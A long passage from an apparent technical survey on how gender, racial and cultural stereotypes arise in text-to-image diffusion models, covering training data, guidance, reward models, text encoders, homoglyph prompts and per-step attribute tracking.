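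βᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where S is any group of the other contributors, F(S) is the diversity of a model trained only on their images, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. In other words, it is the average gain from adding this celebrity's photographs. An exact answer for 50 people would need 2⁵⁰ models, so the researchers sampled groups and briefly fine-tuned a smaller version of the model on each.

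When Lin and colleagues retrained the model without the top 40% of contributors, diversity fell by 7.8%. The highest-ranked celebrities tended to belong to less common demographic clusters. But for random halves of the celebrities, the correlation between predicted and actual diversity rankings was only 0.26. The model also takes no prompt, so there is no concept to stereotype. To study a stereotype, one could replace the diversity measure with the share of images showing turbans for the prompt "a photo of an Iranian person", and rank websites or kinds of captions instead of celebrities.

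### What developers disclose about newer models

All of these methods require the training data, which rarely comes with newer models, but those models still need to be studied. Gupta and Brown found that the share of women in images from the four generations of Stable Diffusion was, on average, 20 to 46 percentage points lower than in US labor statistics. SDXL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

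Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, which the company revised in June 2026 to comply with a California law, describes FLUX's training data as "a proprietary mix" of text and images. The sources include private suppliers, paid contractors, users and AI-generated data, but the disclosure doesn't name any datasets.

The European Union also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is the summary for FLUX 3, which came out in July 2026. It gives the number of images only as more than a billion and doesn't name the private suppliers. It also lists no large public datasets, defined as those that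 make up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used. Taken literally, this means the company combined at least 34 public image datasets.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) grades these summaries. Its *FLUX.3* (2026) gave this one a B for transparency and a C for usefulness, partly because the description of the private data was too vague. Many developers did worse. When enforcement began in August 2026, the lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 models still lacked one (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

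Even a complete summary wouldn't let researchers count associations as they did for LAION-400M, because the form doesn't cover who appears in the images or what the captions contain. Black Forest Labs does disclose that the training data for FLUX 3 include images generated by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. If FLUX.1's pictures of Iranians were among them, FLUX 3 could have learned to draw turbans partly from FLUX.1's stereotypes.

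## What is added after the data: amplification, sampling settings and reward models

The counts by Girrbach and colleagues predict which words are associated with women in Stable Diffusion's images, but they can't show whether the model reproduces the imbalance in its data or exaggerates it. To find out, researchers have to compare the imbalance in the generated images with the imbalance in comparable training images, and it is hard to decide which training images are comparable. If the imbalance is larger in the generated images, the model *amplifies* the bias, and something besides the frequencies in the data must be contributing.

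### An early comparison across 150 occupations

In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (2023), Friedrich, Brack and colleagues introduced Fair Diffusion, which adjusts a model's output with extra text instructions. Before testing it, they looked for gender bias in the LAION-5B training data, CLIP and the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They collected 1.8 million LAION images of more than 150 occupations and compared the share of women in them with the share in images generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter".

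Stable Diffusion amplified the bias in the data for 56% of the occupations, matched it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. Teachers were nearly balanced in the data but not in the output. Coaches were about as skewed in the output as in the data, and designers were less skewed. For "aide", the bias became smaller but changed direction.

If the model simply repeated the frequencies in its data, every occupation would show the same pattern as "coach". Copying is an especially poor explanation for "teacher", because the data had hardly any imbalance. CLIP is one possible source of the discrepancy. An association test found that its vectors for images of men were relatively closer to those for science than to those for the arts, compared with its vectors for images of women (effect size 0.63). But the test used CLIP's image encoder, while Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder. Friedrich and colleagues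 don't attribute the discrepancy to any one component, which seems right given this evidence.

### Captions often state the gender and prompts don't

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked whether apparent bias amplification came from the way training images were compared with generated ones. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation, they sampled 500 LAION images with the occupation in the caption and generated 500 images with each of four prompts. They used CLIP to label gender, and its labels matched the majority of human annotators on 98% of 200 sampled images.

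Their measure of amplification for an occupation is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. Averaged over occupations and prompts, it was 12.57 percentage points for version 1.4.

But 59.5% of the captions revealed the person's gender, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a name, whereas the prompts never did. Captions also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Here is what those two percentages would do to an invented set of 1,000 photographs of mechanics:

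| Photographs | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption states the gender | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Caption doesn't state it | 64 | 560 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Suppose a model learns these photographs and captions perfectly. The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't include a gender, so the model should draw about 10% women, as in the second row. A researcher who compares this with the 20% in the last row will find an amplification of 40 − 30 = 10 points, even though the model hasn't exaggerated any pattern in its training data.

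Seshadri and colleagues made two separate corrections. They removed captions that state a gender, and they replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest in wording to the prompt, as measured by a language model. The second correction helped with words that have several meanings. For "president", a random sample included the heads of a business association and a cricket board, while the closest captions mostly described heads of state, which is also what the model mostly drew. The table shows the amplification that remained in Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points.

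| Training images used for comparison | Average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| No gender stated | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Wording closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both corrections | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears on average, but only half does for the "portrait" prompt. Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions that don't state a gender.

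Much of what looks like amplification therefore comes from how people write the training captions rather than from how many women are in the pictures. The researchers suggest rewriting the captions, which could change the output without replacing any photographs. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained partly on captions written by another model, so the gap between its training captions and users' prompts may be quite different.

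*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still illustrates amplification with this study's example of engineers, who are 25% women in the training data and 10% in the output, without mentioning this correction. The study used the example to show that the apparent amplification disappears after the correction, because women are also 10% of the engineers whose captions state no gender. The example's figures are simplified, however. In the full results for version 1.4, women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample and at most 2.6% of the generated ones, so some amplification would probably remain after the correction.

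### What the corrections leave unexplained

Some gaps are much larger than the average. Women are 31.2% of the technicians in the training sample but at most 0.6% of the technicians version 1.4 generates. If captions state the gender of 30% of the men, as they do for mechanics, they would have to state it for about 99% of the women to explain this gap. That seems unlikely, though other differences between captions and prompts could explain part of the gap.

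The averages also leave out occupations that switch direction. Women are 65.2% of the supervisors in the training sample but between 4.8% and 18.3% of the generated ones, depending on the prompt. This change is larger than most that count as amplification. Four other occupations switched for every prompt in both versions, and the researchers have no explanation.

Estimates of gender balance in the training data also depend on how researchers select the images. Friedrich and colleagues selected images by their similarity to the prompt and found a nearly even gender split among teachers, while Seshadri and colleagues selected them by caption and found that 63% were women. If the second estimate is more accurate, the model's gender bias for "teacher" did not arise from balanced data.

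The generation process may still do harm despite the low figure for training captions, because an average over hundreds of detailed captions can hide an effect that matters for short prompts. Many captions contain clues to the person's gender even if they don't state it. If eight of ten detailed captions almost certainly describe men and the other two almost certainly describe women, guidance makes each result more certain but leaves the average at 20% women. But if a single vague prompt gives 20% women without guidance, the idealized formula for guidance with w = 1 reduces their share to 6%, assuming men and women are equally common overall.

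### The same weights with different settings

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested the generation process in *How I Met Your Bias* by keeping each trained model fixed and varying the guidance strength, the number of denoising steps and the amount of fresh noise added between steps.

Most of their models were small and trained on data with a known bias. In Biased MNIST, each handwritten digit has its own background color, such as red for zero, and a chosen share of the images follow this rule. Multi-Color MNIST uses two colors per digit. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, 95% of the young people are women and 95% of the old people are men.

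With weak guidance and few steps, the models followed the color rule less often than their training data did, and with strong guidance they followed it more often. More steps and more fresh noise also strengthened the bias. In one digit model, changing only the number of steps raised the share of images that followed the rule from 46% to 74%, while the digits looked much the same. The paper is inconsistent about the share in that model's training data, so it's unclear whether 74% counts as amplification.

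The researchers also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and increased the number of sampling steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. The share of men kept rising after a standard quality score had stopped improving. The researchers had no estimate of the share of men in the training data, so the result shows that the bias depends on the number of steps, but not that the model amplifies the bias in its data.

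Roos and colleagues suggest that using few sampling steps causes numerical errors, which push some images toward rarer outcomes. They didn't test this separately. The explanation may not cover all their results, because in the small models the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added fresh noise, while in Stable Diffusion it mattered even without added noise.

A bias percentage therefore describes a model at particular settings. The number of steps explains very little of the skew for lawyers, though, because nearly all the lawyers generated were men at every setting. The wording of the prompt can matter far more. In Seshadri and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, women were 9% of the attorneys for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65% for "A photo of an attorney at work".

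### Guidance pushes away from the average

Guidance can remove an attribute even when most of the training images for a concept have it. In one of Roos and colleagues' digit experiments, most of the nines in the data had a gray background. Strong guidance removed the gray but strengthened the red of the zeros. Gray is close to the average of all the colors, and guidance pushes images away from that average.

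Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate this effect from the rest of the bias. If Q(s) is a group's share in the output at guidance scale s, and T is the target share, then

Q(s) − T = [Q(s) − Q(s₀)] + [Q(s₀) − T]

where s₀ is a reference scale. The first bracket is the *guidance bias* and the second is the *model bias*. They number the scale so that 1 means no guidance, which corresponds to w = 0 in Ho and Salimans's formula. If s₀ = 1 and T is the share in the training data, the second bracket shows how far the model departs from its data without guidance.

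In a test with colored digits, the generated colors departed only slightly from the training data. The share of red in the data ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit, and without guidance the generated shares were within about 2 percentage points of those values. The gap grew with the guidance scale, and about two thirds of that growth came between the two lowest settings. The researchers also tried an older form of guidance that uses a separate classifier. When they trained the classifier on data with the opposite color bias, the same image model's output shifted in the opposite direction.

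*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found similarly small shifts in models trained on celebrity faces and clothing, without text or guidance. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the share of generated images with the attribute differed from the share in the data by an average of 0.7 percentage points for faces and 1 point for clothing. For attributes that come in degrees, the difference was 3 to 5 points. Some of that larger shift probably comes from the classifier, because many images lie close to the line between "present" and "absent", where a slight change can reclassify them.

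Both studies used small models, but they suggest that an image network can reproduce the frequencies in its data quite closely when guidance is off. Guidance is therefore a strong candidate for the cause of the amplification that remains in larger models.

### Why guidance can favor men

Kim and colleagues then compared low and high guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1. They used 25 occupations with US labor statistics and four prompt wordings, which gave 100 pairs. The first two rows below show how often stronger guidance raised the share of the gender that holds the majority in the actual occupation.

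| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with mostly men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Occupations with mostly women | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Share of women below which guidance favors men | 61% | 63% |
| The same threshold after adjusting the empty prompt | 52% | 50% |

Their explanation is that if the empty-prompt prediction that guidance subtracts leans toward women, guidance pushes the image toward men. Suppose women make up 62% of the people the model would draw with an empty prompt and 55% of those it draws for some occupation. Because the occupation's share is lower than the empty prompt's, guidance lowers it further. At FLUX.2's default scale of 4 (w = 3), the idealized formula reduces it from 55% to 34%.

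To test this, the researchers shifted the vector for the empty prompt toward "male". The threshold moved close to 50% in both models, and the difference in amplification between its two sides shrank from 3.8 to 0.3 points in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2. This result makes their explanation fairly convincing, although they inferred the empty prompt's lean from the threshold instead of counting the men and women in images generated without a prompt.

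They suspect the lean could come from developers rebalancing the training data or objective, but can't check because neither is public. If they are right, an attempt to include more women overall may have made some occupations more male at the settings people use.

The StayFair method adjusts the empty prompt for each occupation. On FLUX.2, it reduced the average difference between the highest and lowest share of women across five guidance scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points. Changing the guidance scale also undid some earlier corrections for bias. One version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been fine-tuned to balance the genders at a scale of 7.5, but its share of women still varied by an average of 19.3 points across scales.

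### An audit across guidance scales

Checking every guidance scale requires generating many images. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They decoded the unfinished image at each of 50 denoising steps and used CLIP to score how masculine the person looked, from 0 to 1. They then trained a small transformer to predict how this score changes during generation and used it to simulate new runs without producing images.

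The audit measures the largest gap between the average rating and 0.5 at any tested scale, with a tolerance of 0.10. The table gives the estimated range for that gap.

| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37–0.47 | 0.16–0.26 | Violated |
| Librarian | 0.41–0.51 | 0.34–0.44 | Violated |
| Scientist | 0.07–0.17 | 0.04–0.14 | Inconclusive |

StayFair helped considerably with lawyers but hardly at all with librarians. This would be expected if guidance is only part of the problem, since StayFair doesn't change the model bias. The librarian prompt also described the person as "friendly" and the library as "cozy", a word that Plitsis and colleagues found to be associated with women, so the prompt doesn't test the occupation alone.

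The ranges account for the limited number of simulated runs but not for errors in the simulation. For the scientist prompt, the simulated and real ratings differed by up to 0.09 at some scales, almost as much as the tolerance. The simulation also saves less time than the drop from 5 seconds to 0.26 per run suggests, because the researchers first generated 6,000 real images per prompt, 1,000 at each of six scales. They could have used those images to answer the question at those six scales without the simulation.

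### Reward models as a second source of preferences

A *reward model* scores an image on its visual quality, its match to the prompt or both. Developers use these scores to filter training images, fine-tune generators and choose the best of several outputs. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores also favor certain groups of people.

Their main experiment leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts only the starting noise:

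ε* = argmax_ε R(G(ε, p), p)

G is the generator, p is the prompt and R is the reward model. The procedure changes the noise ε over 100 rounds to raise the score. The generators were three models that produce an image in one step.

To test whether reward models change the apparent race or gender of people in images, the researchers needed varied starting images for neutral prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The generators rarely produce such variety, so the researchers first searched for noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimized that noise with each reward model. They used CLIP to classify the people before and after optimization by comparing them with photographs of real people with self-reported race and gender.

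| Reward model | Images of non-White people that became images of White people |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Images of White people overwhelmingly continued to show White people. More than 39% of the images of women became images of men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

The reward model appears to determine much of the direction of the change. When the researchers ran the optimization in reverse, to lower the score, non-White people mostly remained non-White. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the search had made the noise unusual and any further change let the generator return to its defaults. The exact percentages may still depend on the artificial starting points.

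A second experiment, without a generator, supports this. The researchers scored sets of similar images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to score men higher in jobs held mostly by men and women higher in jobs held mostly by women. They also preferred men in some jobs held mostly by women, but did not prefer women in any job held mostly by men.

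Reward models can affect clothing too. Optimizing with PickScore increased the rate of sexual or otherwise unsafe images by an average of 19 points for women and 7 for men. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the collection of user rankings in which Concept2Concept found sexualized women among the preferred images.

These results show what a reward model favors, but not how much reward models contribute to the bias in a released model. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not fine-tune a generator. Fine-tuning would change the generator's weights and might have a weaker or stronger effect. Filtering training images by score is also common. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for longer than version 1.4 on images selected for their aesthetic score, yet Seshadri and colleagues measured slightly lower uncorrected gender amplification in version 1.5 (12.07 points versus 12.57). That comparison covers only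 gender, so it doesn't rule out an effect on race or clothing.

A developer could therefore balance the pretraining images and still end up with a skewed model after optimizing it for a high reward score. The preference would come partly from the data used to train the reward model. ImageReward, for example, was trained on people's rankings of generated images. If most of the doctors in those images were White men, people had few other doctors to rank highly, and the stereotypes of an earlier generator could have influenced the scores used to improve later generators.

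## Whether the text encoder already holds the stereotype

Data, guidance and reward models can all strengthen an association, but the finished model has to store it somewhere. In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the first place to look is the text encoder. If its vector for "nurse" already encodes an association with women, the image network may only be reproducing that association.

### The same lean at three stages

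Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, looked for such a lean with prompts in groups of three. They took captions containing the word "person" and replaced it with "woman" or "man", keeping the other words and the seed the same. They then measured how close the neutral version was to each of the other two at three stages: the text vectors, the latent after the last denoising step, and the finished image. For the text vectors t, the measure is

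s(neutral, feminine) = average of cos(t_neutral, t_feminine)

and the same with "masculine". The table shows results for 418 captions with five seeds each. Each cell gives the similarity to the feminine version and then to the masculine one.

| Stable Diffusion version | Text vectors | Final latent | Image, measured with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.794 / 0.808 |
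| 2.0 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.797 / 0.817 |
| 2.1 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.755 / 0.782 | 0.805 / 0.820 |

The neutral version is closer to the masculine one in every cell. The researchers found the same pattern with four other sets of prompts, including one about professions, with five other measures of image similarity, and with a single caption run with 1,000 seeds. They conclude that gender bias originates in the text embedding and continues through the rest of the process. An extended version of the paper, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), repeats this conclusion.

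### From a lean to a cause

The argument has three premises:

1. In the encoder's output, neutral prompts are closer to masculine prompts than to feminine ones.
2. The same is true of the final latents and the images.
3. The encoder runs first, and the U-Net can't change its output.

These three premises are well supported, but the conclusion also assumes that the U-Net draws neutral prompts more like masculine ones *because* their text vectors are close, which none of the measurements tests.

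The image network can learn a stereotype that the text encoder doesn't hold. If an encoder gave every word a random vector, the vector for "person" would be no closer to "man" than to "woman". But if most of the training images captioned "person" showed men, the image network would still learn to draw mostly men. A bias in the text vectors could also have little effect on the images. "Man" can mean "human being" in English, so the encoder might place it near "person" for reasons unrelated to images.

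The size of the lean in the table is another reason for doubt. Taking distance as 1 minus similarity, the feminine text vectors in version 1.4 are about 32% farther from the neutral ones than the masculine vectors are. In version 2.0, which uses a different encoder, they are only about 11% farther. In the images, the gap rises from 7% to 11%. Distances in two different vector spaces are only roughly comparable, but a much smaller lean in the text did not lead to a smaller one in the images.

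Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, found an occupation for which the lean changes direction. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 neutral, 100 masculine and 100 feminine images per occupation. The association score of a neutral image x is

Asc(x) = average cos(x, masculine images) − average cos(x, feminine images)

with CLIP vectors standing for the images. A positive score is a lean toward men. For the text score, they put CLIP's vectors for the prompts into the same formula. Most occupations leaned further in the images than in the text, but "chef" leaned female in the text and male in the images. "Computer programmer" seems to switch too, from −0.0039 to 0.0186, although the researchers describe this as amplification.

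The counterexample is not strong. The scores for images of chefs were so close to zero that Wang and colleagues call the occupation neutral elsewhere in the paper. They also measured the images with OpenAI's CLIP, whereas Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different version, OpenCLIP, and they don't specify which of the two supplied the text vectors. The result therefore doesn't prove that the U-Net reversed the encoder's bias, but it does show that bias in the text vectors doesn't reliably predict the direction of bias in the pictures.

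*LightFair* (2025) reports a closer match. For 80 occupations, the researchers compared the text vector's distance from images of men in that job with its distance from images of women. Occupations with a larger difference also had a greater gender imbalance in the 500 images generated for each. In another test of six occupations, the gap was larger between image vectors than between text vectors, and the researchers conclude that the image network amplifies the encoder's bias. But they use absolute differences, which can't show whether an occupation switched direction, as "chef" did.

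They also fine-tuned the encoder alone, so that a word such as "nurse" would be equally far from images of male and female nurses. The generated images became more balanced, but this intervention doesn't settle where the bias came from. The U-Net gets all its information about the prompt from the text vectors, so changing those vectors can counteract a bias that arose in the U-Net. Similarly, adding "male" to the prompt produces more male nurses, but that doesn't show that the word's absence caused the bias. The small experiment in *Bias Begets Bias*, where bias remained despite balanced training pictures, is more direct evidence that the encoder is a source of bias.

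### Objects that the prompt doesn't mention

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia also compared the objects in the images, using a detector to list them and cross-attention maps to see which parts of the picture each word influenced. In most of their prompt sets, objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates whatever the gender word, but the rates for unnamed objects differed significantly in every set. The researchers scored each object from 0 (appeared only with feminine prompts) to 1 (only with masculine ones). In one set of images from version 2.0, bow ties scored 1, baseball teams 0.91, salad 0.22 and veils 0.

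Some of these unnamed objects were in areas the attention maps linked to a word, as a picnic basket might be linked to "picnic". Others, often in the background, were in areas linked to no word, and these also differed by gender. The gender word may therefore affect part of the picture indirectly, with the image network generating a background to match the person. This evidence is only suggestive, because the maps depend on a cutoff and would miss weaker influence from a word.

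### A single letter from another script

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters in prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin "o" and the Greek omicron. Only the text encoder can detect the change. When the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" was a Greek alpha, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. Replacing the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike changed the women's facial features, clothing and jewelry.

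The researchers attribute this to the web data from which the models learned. Captions with Greek letters presumably accompany pictures of Greece more often than other captions do. In CLIP's vector space, characters from the same script formed clusters. The researchers then took the difference between a non-Latin and a Latin character and added it to the vectors of an ordinary English prompt:

t′ = E(prompt) + [E(non-Latin character) − E(Latin character)]

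Here E is the text encoder. With a Korean or Arabic character, the pictures took on the same kind of cultural features as before, even though the prompt contained only Latin letters. So shifting the encoder's output is enough to produce the effect.

They also tested the encoder alone, measuring in standard deviations how much closer a script's characters were than Latin ones to words for the matching culture. For the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the effect ranged from 1.07 for characters used in African languages to 1.86 for Cyrillic, and was significant for all five scripts. For a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages, it ranged from −0.46 to 0.40 and was never significant. This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion's encoder itself links scripts to cultures, because the test doesn't involve the image network.

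Finally, they fine-tuned a copy of the encoder, E′, to ignore five homoglyphs. The loss was

L = −avg cos(E(z), E′(z)) − Σ_h avg cos(E(z), E′(z with h))

where z is an ordinary prompt and "z with h" is the same prompt with one letter replaced by homoglyph h. The first term keeps the vectors of ordinary prompts the same, and the second trains the copy to treat the look-alike as the ordinary letter. After 500 training steps, nearly all of the cultural effect had disappeared from Stable Diffusion's images. Image quality hardly changed (a standard error score went from 17.05 to 17.22).

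Struppek and colleagues call the encoder the main source of the effect. The fine-tuning experiment supports this less than it seems to, because it could hardly have turned out differently. The U-Net receives the encoder's vectors rather than the letters, so two prompts with the same vectors will produce the same picture from the same seed. The result therefore doesn't show which network links the script to the buildings. The encoder might pass on something like "Greek architecture", or it might pass on only "Greek script", with the U-Net having learned which buildings go with it. The test on the encoder alone favors the first possibility, but Struppek and colleagues also write that the interaction between the two networks is crucial.

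The experiment provides little evidence about nationality words. The training targeted only the look-alike letters, so the new encoder presumably associates the word "Greek" with the same things as the old one did.

### Steering gender in the text features

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, intervened on gender features inside the encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the encoder's second-to-last layer. The texts were 257,478 short biographies, each labeled with one of 28 professions and a gender inferred from pronouns. For each profession P, they averaged the features for men and for women and took the difference:

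Δh(P) = μ_male(P) − μ_female(P)

When the model processes a prompt, the method changes the activation z at the position of the profession word:

z′ = z + W_dec(γ Δh(P))

W_dec is the autoencoder's decoder matrix and γ is a small negative number. For a profession outside the 28, the method averages the known directions, giving more weight to those most similar to the new word's features.

If these features caused most of the imbalance, reducing them should make the images much more balanced. The researchers generated ten images for each of 83 professions and averaged the share of whichever gender was more common. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this average fell from 85.18% to 83.49% when the features were reduced, a difference of 14 images out of 830 that could easily be chance. Most of the imbalance remained, since even a perfectly balanced model would average about 62% with ten images per profession.

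The share fell by more than 6% for SDXL, but the model's Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, also fell from 13.79 to 10.25. The three older models had no such drop in score.

The published formula may explain part of the weak result. A negative γ moves every profession toward women, including nurses, who are already usually women in the images. A larger imbalance for "nurse" could therefore cancel out improvements for "plumber".

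A control experiment raises a more serious doubt. The researchers replaced the difference between the male and female averages with the average of all the profession's features, which doesn't isolate gender. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gave a slightly lower share (81.52%) than the gender direction (81.93%). Some of the effect may therefore come from any disturbance to the text vector.

The direction also comes from biographies that indicate gender through names and pronouns, so it may capture the difference between "he" and "she" in a text about a nurse but miss whatever makes "nurse" alone suggest a woman. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the encoder is free of the stereotype. A stronger test would choose the sign of γ for each profession, generate several hundred images, and compare the result with the effect of a random direction of the same size.

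### How attributes develop inside the encoder

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated images from the intermediate layers of text encoders to see what those layers contain. They took the vectors from a layer, applied the encoder's final normalization step and passed the result to the image network. They did this at every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

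Simple and familiar things appeared in earlier layers. In DeepFloyd, common animals such as kangaroos could appear by layer 8 of 24, but rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. In pictures of celebrities, the general human form came before the clothing and hair, and a recognizable face appeared only in the final layers.

One failure resembles a stereotype, because an attribute that usually goes with the concept displaced the one the prompt asked for. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer the researchers tested. They suggest that the word "black" in the prompt pulls the model toward black bears because the phrase "black bear" is common in the training data. But the image network draws all of these pictures, including those from the earliest layers, so the black color could also come from how that network responds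 to a vector for "bear".

Toker and colleagues' method could help find where the turbans come from, although they didn't use it to study stereotypes. A researcher could run it on "a photo of an Iranian person" and count the turbans in the images from each layer of the text encoder. If recognizable people appeared several layers before turbans did, the later layers would probably be adding something that leads to a turban.

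Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, used linear probes instead. Their data covered 1,000 objects that people had rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as whether a bear is dangerous. They generated images from each object's name and trained probes to predict the ratings from CLIP's layers and from the U-Net at each of 50 denoising steps. The probes' average error was lowest at CLIP's final layer, where it was significantly lower than anywhere in the U-Net. They conclude that CLIP determines the meaning and that the U-Net acts as a "visual decoder".

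That conclusion goes too far for stereotypes. The prompts named objects and included no nationalities or professions. The probes for "Is it a person?" and "Is it a specific gender?" were also among the few that failed a significance test in at least one round, probably because nearly all the objects had the same rating on each question.

The ratings also describe an object in general, while a latent represents one particular picture. CLIP's vector for "nurse" might contain a general association with women, but a latent contains the features of one nurse, who may be a man. A probe for the general association would then do worse on the latents even if the U-Net had determined the gender of every nurse. A linear probe can also miss information that is spread over the picture, which Braunstein and colleagues suggest is why the sizes of objects were hard to predict from the U-Net's output.

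### T5 and language models as encoders

The studies of gender and homoglyphs above mostly concern CLIP. T5 learned only from text, so it can't have learned to link "Iranian" with turbans from photographs, though it could have done so from sentences that mention both. If a model with only T5 as its encoder produced as many turbans as one with CLIP, this would suggest that the stereotype comes from the image network or from associations common in written text.

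Toker and colleagues found that the two encoders develop a concept differently. With T5, the pictures progressed from some animal to a mammal to the right species, while with CLIP, the first meaningful picture already resembled the final animal. The two models differ in many ways, so the type of training data may not be the reason. FLUX.1 uses both encoders, but its image network then updates their output.

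Some newer models use a large language model as the text encoder. According to *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), these models followed prompts more closely than models with other encoders, but they also had a larger demographic skew at every level of prompt complexity. Qwen-Image had the largest skew. This comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the models also differ in their training data and image networks.

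A second experiment in the same paper does isolate part of the text side by removing the system prompt, a fixed instruction that the models' developers place before the user's words. Removing it weakened the gender associations in the text vectors of neutral prompts, although the encoder's weights stayed the same. The researchers also turned the vectors back into text and found fewer words related to demographic bias. So an association in the text vectors can depend partly on an instruction that users don't normally see. Unlike the rewritten prompts of commercial services, this instruction can still be present when a researcher runs the model from public weights. A study of where the association is located should therefore test the model with and without it.

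## When the stereotype enters the image

The text encoder finishes before the first denoising step, so studying it can't show when an attribute appears in the image. OASIS includes a method for tracking this, the Stereotype Propagation Index (SPI). Dehdashtian and colleagues used it to follow attributes such as beards and turbans through the denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

### Measuring an attribute at each step

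Write u = −v for the direction in which the latent moves toward the finished image. At each step, the network makes three predictions from the same latent: u for the neutral prompt, u⁺ for a description with the attribute (such as "old") and u⁻ for a description without it (such as "young"). The difference between u⁺ and u⁻ represents the attribute's direction, and SPI is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the actual movement:

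δ = u⁺ − u⁻

SPI = u·δ / (‖u‖ ‖δ‖)

A positive value means the latent is moving toward the attribute, and a negative value means it is moving away. Only the neutral prediction updates the latent, so the measurement doesn't change the picture. SPI relies on the image network's own response to the descriptions, so it doesn't need CLIP to evaluate an unfinished image.

Suppose a latent has only two numbers, one for the beard and one for everything else. The neutral prompt gives u = (3, 4), "bearded" gives u⁺ = (5, 4) and "clean-shaven" gives u⁻ = (1, 4). Then δ = (4, 0) and SPI = 12 / (5 × 4) = 0.6. If the neutral prompt gave (−3, 4) instead, SPI would be −0.6.

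The neutral prediction (3, 4) lies halfway between the other two, yet its SPI is clearly positive. A positive SPI therefore doesn't show that the neutral prompt leans toward the attribute. A better measure of that would be how far u lies along the line from u⁻ to u⁺, which is 0.5 here.

SPI also measures the attribute's share of the movement, not how far the latent moves toward the attribute. With u = (3, 40), the latent moves as far toward a beard as before, but SPI drops to 0.07 because so much else is changing. Real descriptions rarely change only one thing, either: "wearing a turban" may also make the model draw an older man with a beard, in which case a developing beard would raise the SPI for turbans.

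### Beards by step three

In the main FLUX.1 example of an Iranian person, age and beard form within the first three steps and gender emerges at step seven. After step 20, these attributes hardly change. The order is strange, because a face with a beard is nearly always a man's. This order suggests that the steps with high SPI are not exactly the steps at which the model settles an attribute. These step numbers come from a single picture.

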